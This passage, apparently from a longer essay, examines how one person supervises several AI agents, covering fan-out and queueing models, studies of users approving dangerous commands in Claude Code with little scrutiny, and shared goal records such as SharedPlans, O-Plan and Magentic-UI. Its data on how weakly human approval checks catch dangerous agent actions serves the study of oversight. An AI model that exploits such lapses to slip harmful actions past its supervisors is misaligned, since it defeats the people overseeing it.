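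### How many agents one person can serve

When several agents depend on one person, the time she takes over each request also limits how much the others get done. Robotics researchers express this limit as fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep productively at work. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate it from two averages. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back to its best. Then

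fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Suppose each agent can work alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of the organiser's time. While one agent works alone, she can serve five others before it needs her again. The fan-out, or the number of agents she can manage at once, is therefore 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* derives the same formula from the share of attention that each robot demands. Here each agent takes two minutes in every twelve, or one-sixth of her time, so six agents take all of it.

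If the organiser also needs a minute to remember what an agent was doing before she can answer it, each interaction takes three minutes, and the fan-out falls to 10 ÷ 3 + 1, or about 4.3. She can then manage four agents, a third fewer than she could without the delay. Crandall and colleagues include this delay in their model, and they note that a robot's performance may keep falling while its operator catches up, so she has to return to it before its performance reaches the threshold.

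Making agents more independent does not always raise fan-out by much. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that accepts instructions in formal logic. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that the person gains nothing. Slowing a robot down can also lengthen neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach its next obstacle. Similarly, a travel agent that took an hour over each booking would need the organiser less often, but she would gain nothing from the delay.

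The formula gives an upper limit for identical robots whose work does not overlap. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can work alone for long enough to let the person attend to the others. Suppose the travel agent needs five minutes of attention, the catering agent needs two, and the venue agent can work alone for only six. Attending to the first two takes seven minutes, so the team fails the test, even if the organiser would have plenty of free time over the whole morning. She might still manage all three by answering the venue agent between the other two, so the order of her replies matters as well as their total length.

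The two averages also depend on the person. Olsen and Goodrich expect the effort per robot to rise with the number of robots, because the operator has to remember the states of more robots. If the extra minute of recovery comes from managing six agents instead of three, the organiser cannot manage six. They also observed that people who distrust a robot step in long before it needs them.

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the time a robot can work unaided from the time its operator thinks it can. In their user study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people managed. If the organiser believes she can leave an agent for only four minutes, she will check it every four minutes, and her fan-out will be about three even if the agent could have worked alone for ten minutes. If she instead leaves it for twenty minutes, it will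 sit idle for the last ten.

### Why agents wait even below the limit

A team of six agents reaches its full fan-out only if each request arrives just as the organiser finishes the one before, so that no agent waits. In practice, requests bunch together. Sometimes no agent needs her, and she cannot save that free time for later. At other times, three agents stop at once, and the last has to wait while she answers the other two.

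A standard queueing calculation can estimate the delay. Suppose working and answering times are exponentially distributed. Each agent works alone for ten minutes on average, then stops until the organiser answers its request, and she takes requests in order of arrival.

| Agents | Average time per answer | Share of time she is busy | Average wait before she turns to a request | Average number of agents at work |
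|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 minutes | 60% | 1.3 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2 minutes | 81% | 2.8 minutes | 4.0 |
| 4 | 3 minutes | 76% | 2.8 minutes | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3 minutes | 93% | 6.4 minutes | 3.1 |

With six agents and two-minute answers, a request waits nearly three minutes on average, even though the organiser is free for almost a fifth of the time. An average of four agents are at work, compared with five if requests never overlapped. With four agents, the average wait is still 1.3 minutes. When answers take three minutes, increasing the team from four agents to six more than doubles the wait and adds only about half an agent's worth of work.

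This calculation assumes that the organiser notices every request at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added waiting times to a simulation of identical, independent drones. The predicted number that one operator could control fell by up to 67%, mainly because the operator lost situation awareness, or the grasp of what is going on. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, a set of course slides on that research, separate the delay before the operator notices a problem from the time a drone waits in line behind others and the time the operator needs to solve its problem.

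Cummings and Mitchell also modelled a highly automated system in which the operator steps in only when needed. The delay from lost awareness still reduced capacity by 36%, even though this design should remove most of the queue. These predictions depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they suggest that letting the workshop agents go ahead unless the organiser objects would not remove the problem, because she would first have to notice something to object to.

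### Agents that keep working while they wait

A queue does less harm if the agents in it can do other work while they wait. Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, tested this with 200 simulated searchers, far too many for a person to direct individually. Each participant supervised a ten-minute search for five missing people. The searchers found items scattered over a map, and the participant had to keep or reject each one. Some items came from the missing people's backpacks, but many were irrelevant.

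The experiment compared three ways of controlling the searchers. Under adaptive autonomy, the searchers decided when to move from a broad sweep to a close search, and the participant only judged the items. Under adjustable autonomy, only the participant could change what the searchers were doing, and they stopped and waited after finishing an assigned area. Under mixed initiative, the participant could direct the searchers anywhere, but the searchers chose their own next area after finishing one.

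In the first experiment, with twelve participants, the researchers doubled the number of irrelevant items from 200 to 400. Under mixed initiative, the average time from finding an item to judging it roughly quadrupled, from 511 simulation steps to 2,059, but the participants did not find significantly fewer people. The searchers had kept covering ground while items waited to be judged. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the performance of a team whose members stopped at every item would surely have dropped more.

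The method of control made no significant difference to the main results of that experiment. In the second, which had eighteen participants, Hardin and Goodrich made the searchers slower and worse at spotting things, so that human guidance mattered more. Mixed initiative then had the highest estimated probability of success, about 57%, followed by adjustable and then adaptive autonomy. Mixed initiative and adjustable autonomy tied on the number of people found, and both did better than adaptive autonomy. Participants also judged items faster under mixed initiative, taking 550 steps on average, compared with 923 under adjustable autonomy. Under adjustable autonomy, searchers were idle 18% of the time, partly because participants were busy and partly because they hadn't noticed that a searcher had finished.

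Hardin and Goodrich draw two requirements from this for mixed-initiative control of large teams. The agents must be able to make progress in most circumstances without waiting for a person, and the interface must let the person quickly understand and change what several agents are doing. They add that the person and the agents should have complementary abilities. In the search, people were better at picking likely areas, while the agents were better at covering ground systematically. People also did some of their work poorly, often sending agents across the map when closer ones were free.

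The idle searchers are reasonable evidence for the first requirement. The evidence for the second is weaker, because no participant used a worse interface. Hardin and Goodrich inferred from how the search went that the interface helped, and they present both requirements as lessons for later research to check.

The workshop agents have less freedom than a searcher, who can always walk on after reporting a glove. The catering agent can compare menus while it waits for permission to pay the deposit, but eventually all its remaining work will depend on the answer. If it goes ahead on a guess, it may have to undo the work later.

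### Habitual approval

Queues and lost context affect people who answer requests carefully, but people can also cope with many requests by answering them carelessly. If the organiser received a hundred approval requests a day, reading each for thirty seconds would take her fifty minutes, while glancing at each for three seconds would take five. When nearly all the requests are harmless, the result would be the same on most days, and each harmless request would give her another reason to keep glancing.

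The largest test of this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a company post about its coding agent, which can ask the user's permission before each command it runs. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run.

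The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session, while testers who had already seen fifty or more prompts caught about 5%.

Catch rates this low can make an approval request worthless. In the earlier example of the catering contracts, each confirmation saved 0.5 on average, more than the 0.2 it took to ask, but that assumed the organiser would spot every wrong contract. If she spotted 13.6% of them, a confirmation would save about 0.07, and at 5% it would save 0.025. At c = 0.2, she would have to catch at least 40% to make the request worthwhile. A glance takes less effort than a proper reading, so a request she only glances at may still be worth slightly more than the effort it takes, but it can't be relied on as a full check.

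Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automated check by default, and poor human review strengthened its case. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and developers whose own databases were at risk might read the prompts more carefully. But even if those developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

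The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habit, though tired testers would show the same pattern. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to insert the dangerous prompt. If the vendor inserted it at set times, the testers who had already reached fifty prompts would have been the fastest clickers, and they might have been careless from the start.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The figure alone does not show this, since most commands are probably safe and an attentive person would approve them too. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so the same product can evidently get people to object.

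However, people may object to plans more often because they have more reason to. A plan contains many choices, any of which the user might want to change, and rejecting it early wastes little work. A command is usually a small step in something the user has already agreed to. To show that people review plans more carefully, a study would have to plant known faults in both plans and commands and compare how many faults people caught in each. The usage figures do show that people's answers change what the agent does far more often for plans, so people with limited attention should focus on plans unless the rare bad command would do much more damage.

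Many users reduce the number of prompts themselves. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. In effect, these users decided that the requests weren't worth their attention, but they may have been judging by the requests they remembered, nearly all of which would have been harmless.

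### Stepping in instead of approving

Someone who stops approving each action can still supervise by watching and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, when it still asked for approval by default. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

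Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users interrupt more because they let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong, while newcomers approve each step beforehand and so have little to interrupt. That seems plausible, but experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction under either approach. The data do not show whether the interruptions came in time or how many mistakes users missed.

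In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more as tasks became more complex, but its questions increased faster. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

An agent following the value-of-information rule would also ask more often on complex tasks, because they usually leave more undecided. The frequency alone cannot show that the questions were worth asking, and Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been unnecessary or badly timed. But more frequent questions on complex tasks mean that fan-out, the number of agents one person can manage, depends heavily on what the agents are doing. If harder work cut the time an agent could be left alone from ten minutes to five, an organiser who needed two minutes per answer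 could manage three agents instead of six.

Claude itself sorted the reasons for stopping into groups. The agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). It also stopped to get test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), get passwords or other access (12%) and get approval for an action (11%). People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of these exchanges were about facts the person could have written down beforehand.

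Approving each step also becomes less practical as a task grows. When other companies' agents used Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. Complex work seems to get less step-by-step supervision, even though it produces more questions.

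### When people feel less busy and find the work more demanding

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they supervise their coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as running a privileged command or connecting to an outside service. The share among the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant, so developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving actions.

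Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much and how long people had used agents, but the survey was taken at a single point in time, so it cannot show the cause. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a visible list of changes gives people something concrete to check.

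Approving a request without close review can be reasonable, for example when a developer has seen the same harmless command a hundred times. It is harder to justify for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% of the developers often approved without a close look. The survey relied on self-reports from volunteers who were still using agents, so it leaves out anyone who found the supervision bad enough to stop using them.

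These developers still wanted their agents to consult them in some situations. Sixty-five percent wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. More of them reported intervening because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%) than because it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). Permission prompts for individual commands do little about a misunderstood task, because each command can be safe even when the agent is doing the wrong job.

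Eighty-three percent of the developers said agents had reduced their workload, yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. The most demanding activities were reviewing code they had not written, tracking changes across files, sessions or agents, and coping with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete.

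A developer who used to spend eight hours writing a program and now spends three checking one has less work, but each hour may be harder. The survey had one question about the amount of work and others about the difficulty of supervising, and "overload" could refer to either. It could also refer to a failure that the person does not feel. The testers who approved a dangerous command may have found the session easy, since clicking "yes" takes almost no effort. If asked, they might have said they did not feel overloaded.

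A useful definition of overload is that adding more requests makes a person's answers worse or later, or puts her under more strain than she would willingly accept. She can therefore have a lighter workload than last year and still be overloaded. Researchers would need to measure strain, waiting time and the share of bad requests that she catches, because an improvement in one can hide a decline in another. Saving the workshop agents' questions until lunchtime would protect the organiser's concentration, but the agents might be idle all morning. Letting them act without approval would shorten her queue of requests, but she would then have to watch them.

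Removing harmless requests looks like the exception, since it should reduce both the interruptions and the queue, and might get people to read the requests that remain. Wu and colleagues hypothesize, for future studies to test, that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. The decline among Anthropic's testers fits this hypothesis, but that study didn't test whether people catch more dangerous requests when the harmless ones are removed.

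## What a shared goal representation contains and how it is kept up to date

Some questions that interrupt the organiser are about things she could have written down once. A shared goal representation is a lasting, structured record of what a person wants and why, which both that person and the agents can read and revise.

Suppose the organiser had begun by telling the venue agent to book a venue near the station. That is a task, and the goal behind it is that guests who walk with difficulty can attend. An agent given only the task has to rule out the university hall, which is across town, or ask about it. If it is also given the goal, it can suggest the hall with taxis from the station.

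Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) write in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* that AI systems usually lack this kind of information. Even when a worker describes a request fully, its purpose tends to stay in her head or be scattered across documents and conversations.

### How it differs from a prompt, a plan and a guess

A prompt is a message that starts a piece of work. It may include the goal, but people usually write it for one agent on one occasion. If the organiser tells the venue agent about her guests in a prompt, she'll have to repeat the information to the travel agent.

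A plan lists steps, and people can share a goal without sharing a plan. Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, describes two flatmates, John and Bob, who agree to clean their living room. John wants to go out and buy environmentally friendly cleaning products, while Bob wants to use the cheap ones they already have, so their plans clash. They could also follow the same plan for different reasons. John might want a clean room while Bob is looking for a lost earphone. If Bob found the earphone under the sofa, he might lose interest in cleaning, and John could not have predicted that from the plan.

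A reward function gives every outcome a number, so a program can learn or choose whatever scores highest. The values of 1 and −2 for wanted and unwanted hotel rooms are a small example. A goal record is less complete. The entry "Guests who walk with difficulty can attend" doesn't specify how many pounds a step-free entrance is worth, so an agent may still have to ask. But the organiser can read the entry and notice if it is wrong.

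The probability p in the hotel example is the travel agent's private guess about what the organiser wants. She can't see it, so she can correct it only after it has led to a bad booking or a needless question. If the agent writes the guess in the record and marks it as a guess, she can correct it before anyone acts on it.

Common ground is what the people and agents mutually know, believe and assume, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, by Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, takes the idea from Clark and Brennan's work on human conversation. An organiser and an assistant who have run five workshops together may have plenty of common ground and no record of it. A record can also exist without common ground. Bansal and colleagues point out that stating a goal is not enough if the agent misunderstands or ignores it, so the person needs a way to check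 what the agent has understood.

### A goal graph for the workshop

The table shows part of a record for the workshop. "Standing" shows whether the person responsible has endorsed an entry or an agent has only inferred it.

| Goal or constraint | Reason | Test of success | Priority | Set by | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a two-day workshop for forty people | To start joint research between two departments | All twenty talks take place | Essential | Organiser | Endorsed |
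| Guests who walk with difficulty can attend | Everyone invited should be able to take part in the workshop | A step-free route from the station to every session | Essential | Organiser | Endorsed |
| Hold the sessions on campus | Students can drop in between lectures (venue agent's guess) | Every room is on campus | Preferred | Organiser | Goal endorsed, reason inferred |
| Speakers arrive before their talks | The workshop depends on the talks | Each speaker is in town the evening before or by 9 a.m. | Essential | Travel agent | Endorsed |
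| Spend no more than £9,000 on travel and hotels | The grant has a fixed limit | Total of all bookings | Essential | Head of department | Endorsed |
| No speaker has to travel home overnight | The organiser paid for extra nights before the workshop | Every speaker is home or in a hotel by 11 p.m. | Unknown | Travel agent | Inferred |

The accessibility goal has two possible sets of subgoals. The venue agent can book a step-free venue beside the station, or it can book step-free rooms on campus while the travel agent arranges taxis. When the organiser turned down the conference centre because she wanted to stay on campus, she gave up the first set but kept the goal. If the record had contained only "book a venue near the station", deleting that entry would have removed any sign that some guests need help.

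The last two entries may conflict. Suppose the bookings so far come to £8,600, and another night for eleven speakers costs £1,100. The extra night would bring the total to £9,700, £700 over the limit. The limit is endorsed, while the goal about travelling overnight is only the travel agent's inference, so the agent shouldn't book the rooms. It could ask the organiser how much the journey home matters. Even if she thinks it essential, she may not be able to raise a limit that the head of department set.

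Molinaro and colleagues want goal records to capture two relationships that psychologists call equifinality, when several routes lead to the same goal, and counterfinality, when an action that helps one goal obstructs another. Their proposed graph doesn't have to be a tree, because one activity can serve several goals. The campus taxis, for example, help guests attend and make it possible to stay on campus.

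They suggest describing each goal by answering seven questions:

- What outcome does the person want, and what would count as success?
- Who is responsible for it?
- Who else has a stake in it?
- When should it happen?
- Where does the work take place, including which files and applications it involves?
- Why does it matter, meaning which broader goals does it serve?
- How will people reach it, meaning through which subgoals?

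The answers to "why" and "how" form the links of the graph. Each entry can also have a completion status, a history of changes and a note of whether a person wrote it or a system proposed it. A missing answer can point to work someone still has to do. For instance, if nobody is listed as responsible for the taxis, someone may still need to arrange them.

The workshop table has a separate column for priority because none of the seven questions covers how much one goal matters compared with another. A deadline gives some indication of urgency, but it wouldn't help the travel agent choose between the spending limit and the speakers' comfort.

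### What partners need to believe and intend

Theories of joint work help to explain what such a record is for. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) set out what a group must believe and intend to have a collaborative plan, or SharedPlan. In their main example, Kate and Dan make dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make dessert together. Their SharedPlan has three parts:

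1. They mutually believe that they will use a certain recipe for the dinner. Each believes this, believes that the other believes it, and so on.
2. Each intends that they make the dinner, and that the other succeed with their share.
3. Each has a plan for their own dish, and they have a joint plan for the dessert.

Here, a recipe for an action α is a set of smaller actions β₁ … βₙ and constraints ρ₁ … ρₘ such that doing the smaller actions under those constraints counts as doing α.

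The second part relies on a distinction between intending to do something and intending that something be the case. Kate intends to make the appetizer, so she has to work out how and eventually do it. She also intends that Dan be able to make the lasagna. This doesn't oblige her to cook it, but she shouldn't plan to use the only suitable pan while he needs it, and her intention may lead her to help him.

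A shared record can leave out most of each agent's working notes. Kate doesn't need to know the details of Dan's lasagna recipe. Similarly, the travel agent doesn't need the catering agent's menus, but it needs to know that lunch starts at noon so that it can choose trains that arrive in time.

Grosz and Kraus also allow for incomplete plans. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without choosing a recipe, in which case her plan includes an intention to find one. A plan becomes more complete as people make decisions and exchange information, and less complete if someone can't do their share and the group has to look for another method. On this account, a workshop record can include "get guests from the station to campus" without a method for doing it.

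Each intention in the theory also has a context, which includes any constraints on the action, as well as the larger action it is part of. The "reason" column in the workshop table serves the same purpose. Grosz and Kraus meant the theory as a specification for designers, not as a program to be run directly.

### The duty to tell a partner

A partner may learn something that changes whether a goal is worth pursuing. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) gives the example of two drivers in a convoy, with A leading until B knows the way home. Suppose each intends only to do his part as long as the other does. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he can abandon the goal and drive off without telling B. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. The drivers need some commitment to each other, and *Teamwork* (Cohen and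 Levesque, 1991) also uses this commitment to distinguish a convoy from ordinary traffic.

Levesque and colleagues start with individual commitment. Someone committed to a goal p believes that p is not yet true and wants it to become true. They keep wanting it until they believe that it is true, that it never will be, or that their reason for wanting it no longer holds.

This definition fails if it treats the two drivers as one person, because one of them may know something the other doesn't. The researchers therefore define a weak goal, which a partner has in any of three situations:

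- They want p to become true and don't believe that it already is.
- They believe p is true and want this to become a mutual belief.
- They believe p can never be true and want this to become a mutual belief.

Two partners are jointly committed to a goal if they mutually believe that it has not yet been achieved and that both want to achieve it. The commitment ends only when they mutually believe that they have achieved the goal, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it has gone. Until then, they must also continue to believe that each has at least a weak goal, which is either to achieve the original goal or to let the other know that it no longer applies. A partner who privately discovers that the goal has been achieved or is impossible therefore still has to tell the other.

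Suppose the venue agent learns that the lift in the library is broken. It should tell the organiser and the travel agent, which might otherwise keep booking taxis to a building that some guests can't use. If those guests cancel, their taxis are no longer needed, but an agent can detect this from the record only if someone has linked the taxis to the guests.

Levesque and colleagues used the convoy example partly to criticize the first version of SharedPlans, by Grosz and Sidner. Grosz and Kraus accept that this version did not adequately cover commitment to joint work, and their fix includes the intentions that partners succeed.

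Joint-commitment theory does not account for the burden of notifying people, which limits its use in mixed-initiative work. It assumes that partners can always reach mutual belief, and it imposes the same duty to inform partners for every joint goal, however minor. An organiser with three agents could receive a notice after every booking. An agent could instead mark the booking as done in the shared record, but that produces mutual belief only if she reads the entry and the agent knows that she has. Marking the record is probably enough for a completed booking, but the agent should message her about a broken lift.

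### Plans as constraints on behaviour

These theories describe what partners believe and intend, but a working system also needs something the partners can edit. Tate (1997), in *Multi-agent Planning via Mutually Constraining the Space of Behaviour*, proposed a common representation for a user and O-Plan, a planning program for logistics and crisis response. It treats a plan as a set of constraints, each of which rules out some of the things the user and program might do. Any behaviour that satisfies all the constraints is acceptable.

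The representation had several kinds of entry:

- Nodes are usually activities that the plan must include, such as booking two rooms.
- Ordering and variable constraints limit the timing of activities and the things involved in them. The venue agent might have to confirm the hall before the catering agent orders lunch, and all the speakers might have to stay in the same hotel.
- Auxiliary constraints cover matters such as resources, locations and authority. The venue agent might be allowed to spend £500 without approval.
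- Issues are matters still to settle, such as how guests will get from the station to the hall.

The user and planner can both add constraints, in any order. The organiser might require a campus venue, and the venue agent might then exclude the days when the hall is full. She could then choose between the remaining dates without specifying the rest of the plan.

Tate also wanted the user to authorise planning for each phase down to a certain level of detail, where the planner would stop and leave any remaining work on its agenda. The user would authorise the execution of each phase separately. The travel agent, for example, might plan the outward journeys down to individual trains but only choose a day for the journeys home, without booking either. This would give an agent more room for initiative than requiring approval for every action, but still limit it. In 1997, however, O-Plan had only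 a simple menu for authorising plans, and Tate's position paper does not report a test of the fuller scheme.

Constraints alone may not show the purpose of a plan. For example, a rule that the venue must be within 300 metres of the station excludes the university hall even if the guests who needed a venue that close have cancelled. *&lt;I-N-C-A&gt;* (Tate, 2003) describes a later version that added annotations where people and programs could record the reasons for their decisions. Polyak and Tate had argued that mixed-initiative planning systems need an explicit record of such reasons.

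The later version also included an experiment with writing issues as questions, because users had confused issues written as actions with the activities in the plan. In some practical applications, people raised or answered the issues and chose new activities, the software kept the detailed constraints consistent, and both recorded reasons.

### Magentic-UI's editable plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which a user and agents based on language models share an editable plan. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, assigns work to other agents that browse the web, write code or handle files. It treats the user as another team member.

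If a task seems unclear, the Orchestrator asks a clarifying question. It then displays a plan in which each step has a title, details and the name of the agent responsible. To make a spreadsheet of recent research papers, for instance, the browsing agent searches for the papers and the coding agent puts their details into a file. The user can edit the steps, request changes in a message, ask for a new plan or accept the current one. After an edit, the Orchestrator updates the plan for another review, and work begins only once the user accepts it. If the agents later need a new plan, the user has to approve that too.

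Mozannar and colleagues wrote the plan's steps in ordinary language so that the user and the agents could share the same version. A plan written as a Python program could contain more complex instructions, but fewer people could read it. Users can also save a successful plan and reuse it for a similar task.

The steps have no field for reasons. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a laptop charger and the agent plans to look on Amazon. The user knows that only Microsoft's website officially sells it, so she edits the step. If Microsoft has run out, the agent can't tell from the edited plan whether another shop would do. A goal entry requiring a genuine charger would help the agent decide.

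Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web searches, calculations and reading files. GPT-4o powered the agents, and a language model also played the user. This simulated user commented on plans, helped when the agents got stuck, and gave a final answer if they failed to give one. It ran either on o4-mini, a stronger model than GPT-4o, or on GPT-4o with a human-written plan for solving each task.

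| Simulated user | Tasks completed | Tasks in which the agents asked for help | Average requests in those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | – | – |
| Stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Same model with extra information | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

The informed user raised the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points, but it supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. If all those answers were correct, they would account for most of the gain. The user also accidentally revealed the answer in about 6% of the tasks that the agents answered. The experiment combined comments on the plan with help during the work, so we can't tell how much the shared plan contributed.

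The low number of help requests is also a poor measure of the total burden on a real user, because it doesn't appear to include reviewing the plans. The researchers ran these tests in April and May 2025, and agents based on current models would probably need less help with the same questions.

Mozannar and colleagues also observed twelve people using Magentic-UI for an hour each. All had some experience with agents, but none had used this system. The participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money.

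Participants often edited the plan before work began, usually to add personal preferences. This fits the finding that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see. Many also changed the plan while the agents were working, with mixed success. Three were disappointed that the system did not adopt their changes. One complained that "it had a set idea of what it wanted to do".

Five participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague, so a visible plan had not removed the need to ask. Two of them preferred to be asked several questions at once. Others found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan after requesting the change themselves. Some also wanted to see more clearly what had changed.

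The system scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and 41.7% of participants said they would like to use it frequently. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the editable plan helped or hindered people. It also didn't test saved plans, which matter most over longer periods.

### How people and agents make and revise entries

Molinaro and colleagues propose a goal layer that would persist across tasks and be available to the various AI systems a person uses at work. Their paper makes an argument and reports no experiment of its own. They reason that people don't always know or express their goals, so a system has to help make them explicit. Goals also change and belong to larger networks, so in their view the system should keep revising its entries and linking tasks to their purposes.

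A person can enter a goal directly or through a conversation. For example, the organiser might say she wants an accessible venue, and the venue agent could ask what that includes before adding a test of success. But *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008, cited by Molinaro and colleagues) found that decision makers often omitted objectives they later recognised as important.

Agents can fill some of these gaps by inferring goals from messages, documents and actions, but most of this evidence is about the past, while a goal is about the future. The travel agent can explain the first set of hotel bookings by assuming that the organiser cares about the speakers' comfort. If the organiser cared only that they arrived in time, as she may have, this assumption would mislead the agent about the journey home.

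Molinaro and colleagues therefore favour a mixture of the two methods, in which agents propose goals and people edit, endorse or reject them. They also cite a reason besides accuracy for involving people. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) found that people were more likely to act on goals they had written themselves than on goals written by AI, even when the AI's goals were equally relevant and better formulated.

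The entry about overnight travel could change as follows. On Thursday, the travel agent infers the goal and marks it as provisional. On Friday, it needs to decide about the hotel, so it shows the entry to the organiser. She replaces it with "speakers with journeys of more than five hours may stay another night" and endorses the new version. Four speakers qualify, which adds £400 and brings the total to exactly £9,000, so the goal no longer conflicts with the spending limit. If the rail union calls off the strike, the agent can close the entry, and the history will still show why the rooms seemed necessary.

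Molinaro and colleagues recommend that a system retrieve only the goals relevant to each request, rather than the entire graph, and use them to make specific choices, such as the format of a report. If a goal substantially changes the result, the user should be able to see and correct the assumptions involved. Asking for clarification matters most when plausible interpretations would lead to very different actions, which is close to the value-of-information rule.

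### How records go wrong

One objection is that people discover many goals only by doing the work. The organiser may not realise that she wants students to drop in until the venue agent suggests a building far from their lectures. Molinaro and colleagues reply that some entries should remain provisional, especially in exploratory work such as research. This seems right, but late discoveries can still waste effort. Agents on MCP-Atlas gained little from learning the goal after they had done much of the work, so an agent should first try to settle the goals that affect most of its later steps.

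Agents may also treat an inferred goal as an endorsed one. Suppose the catering agent reads the travel agent's guess about extra nights and orders eleven breakfasts. The travel agent might then take the breakfast order as evidence that the organiser wants the speakers to stay. The two agents would appear to agree, although both relied on the same guess. Marking each entry as inferred or endorsed helps, but only if agents keep the mark when they copy the entry and check it before acting. An agent shouldn't count the organiser's silence as endorsement, because she may never have opened the record.

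An endorsed entry can go out of date, and the agent can use the thresholds for acting and asking to estimate roughly how often to check it. In the original hotel example, the agent should book without asking only if it is at least 90% sure. Suppose there is a 2% chance each day that the organiser changes her mind without updating the record. The probability that an entry is still right would then fall from 100% to 90% in about five days. If she could cancel an unwanted room at a loss of 0.3, the agent could rely on the entry for nearly eight weeks, until that probability fell to a third.

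A fixed review date for every entry would therefore waste effort on harmless preferences and might come too late for expensive commitments. It makes more sense to check an entry shortly before an action that depends on it. Some changes should also trigger an immediate check. For example, if the guests who need taxis cancel, every entry made for their benefit needs to be checked again.

Keeping the record up to date may take more effort than answering questions. Suppose writing an entry takes the organiser 0.3 units of effort, and checking it each week for four weeks takes 0.05 each time. The total is 0.5, so if answering a question takes 0.2, the entry has to prevent at least three questions to save effort. The accessibility goal could easily do so, because it affects the rooms, hotels, taxis and seating. A preference for round tables probably affects only one decision, so the venue agent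 might as well ask when it reaches that decision.

Molinaro and colleagues recognise that asking users to endorse every change would be a burden, and suggest combining existing entries, new evidence and occasional requests for input. Too many requests could also lead users to approve goals carelessly, as they do with permission prompts. If three agents propose fifty goals on Thursday, the organiser may accept them all without reading them, leaving the record with fifty guesses marked as endorsed. Agents could leave most guesses provisional and ask about one only when an important action depends on it.

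People who share a record may disagree about what it should contain. The head of department wants to save money, while the organiser wants the speakers to be comfortable. Molinaro and colleagues expect visible goals to help collaborators notice such differences, but they don't provide a way to settle them. Grosz and Kraus say that groups need ways to choose a recipe and assign work, but they don't fully specify those processes either. In *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, Grosz and Hunsberger make group decision-making, and the way people update their intentions afterwards, central to their explanation of collective intentions.

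A practical record could keep both views, name who holds each, and specify who may decide. Tate's authority constraints are a starting point, since they can limit which parts of a plan each participant may change. For example, the head of department could control the total budget while the organiser decides how to spend it. If both claimed authority over the same choice, this wouldn't help, and the agent should ask them to resolve the conflict rather than follow the newer entry.

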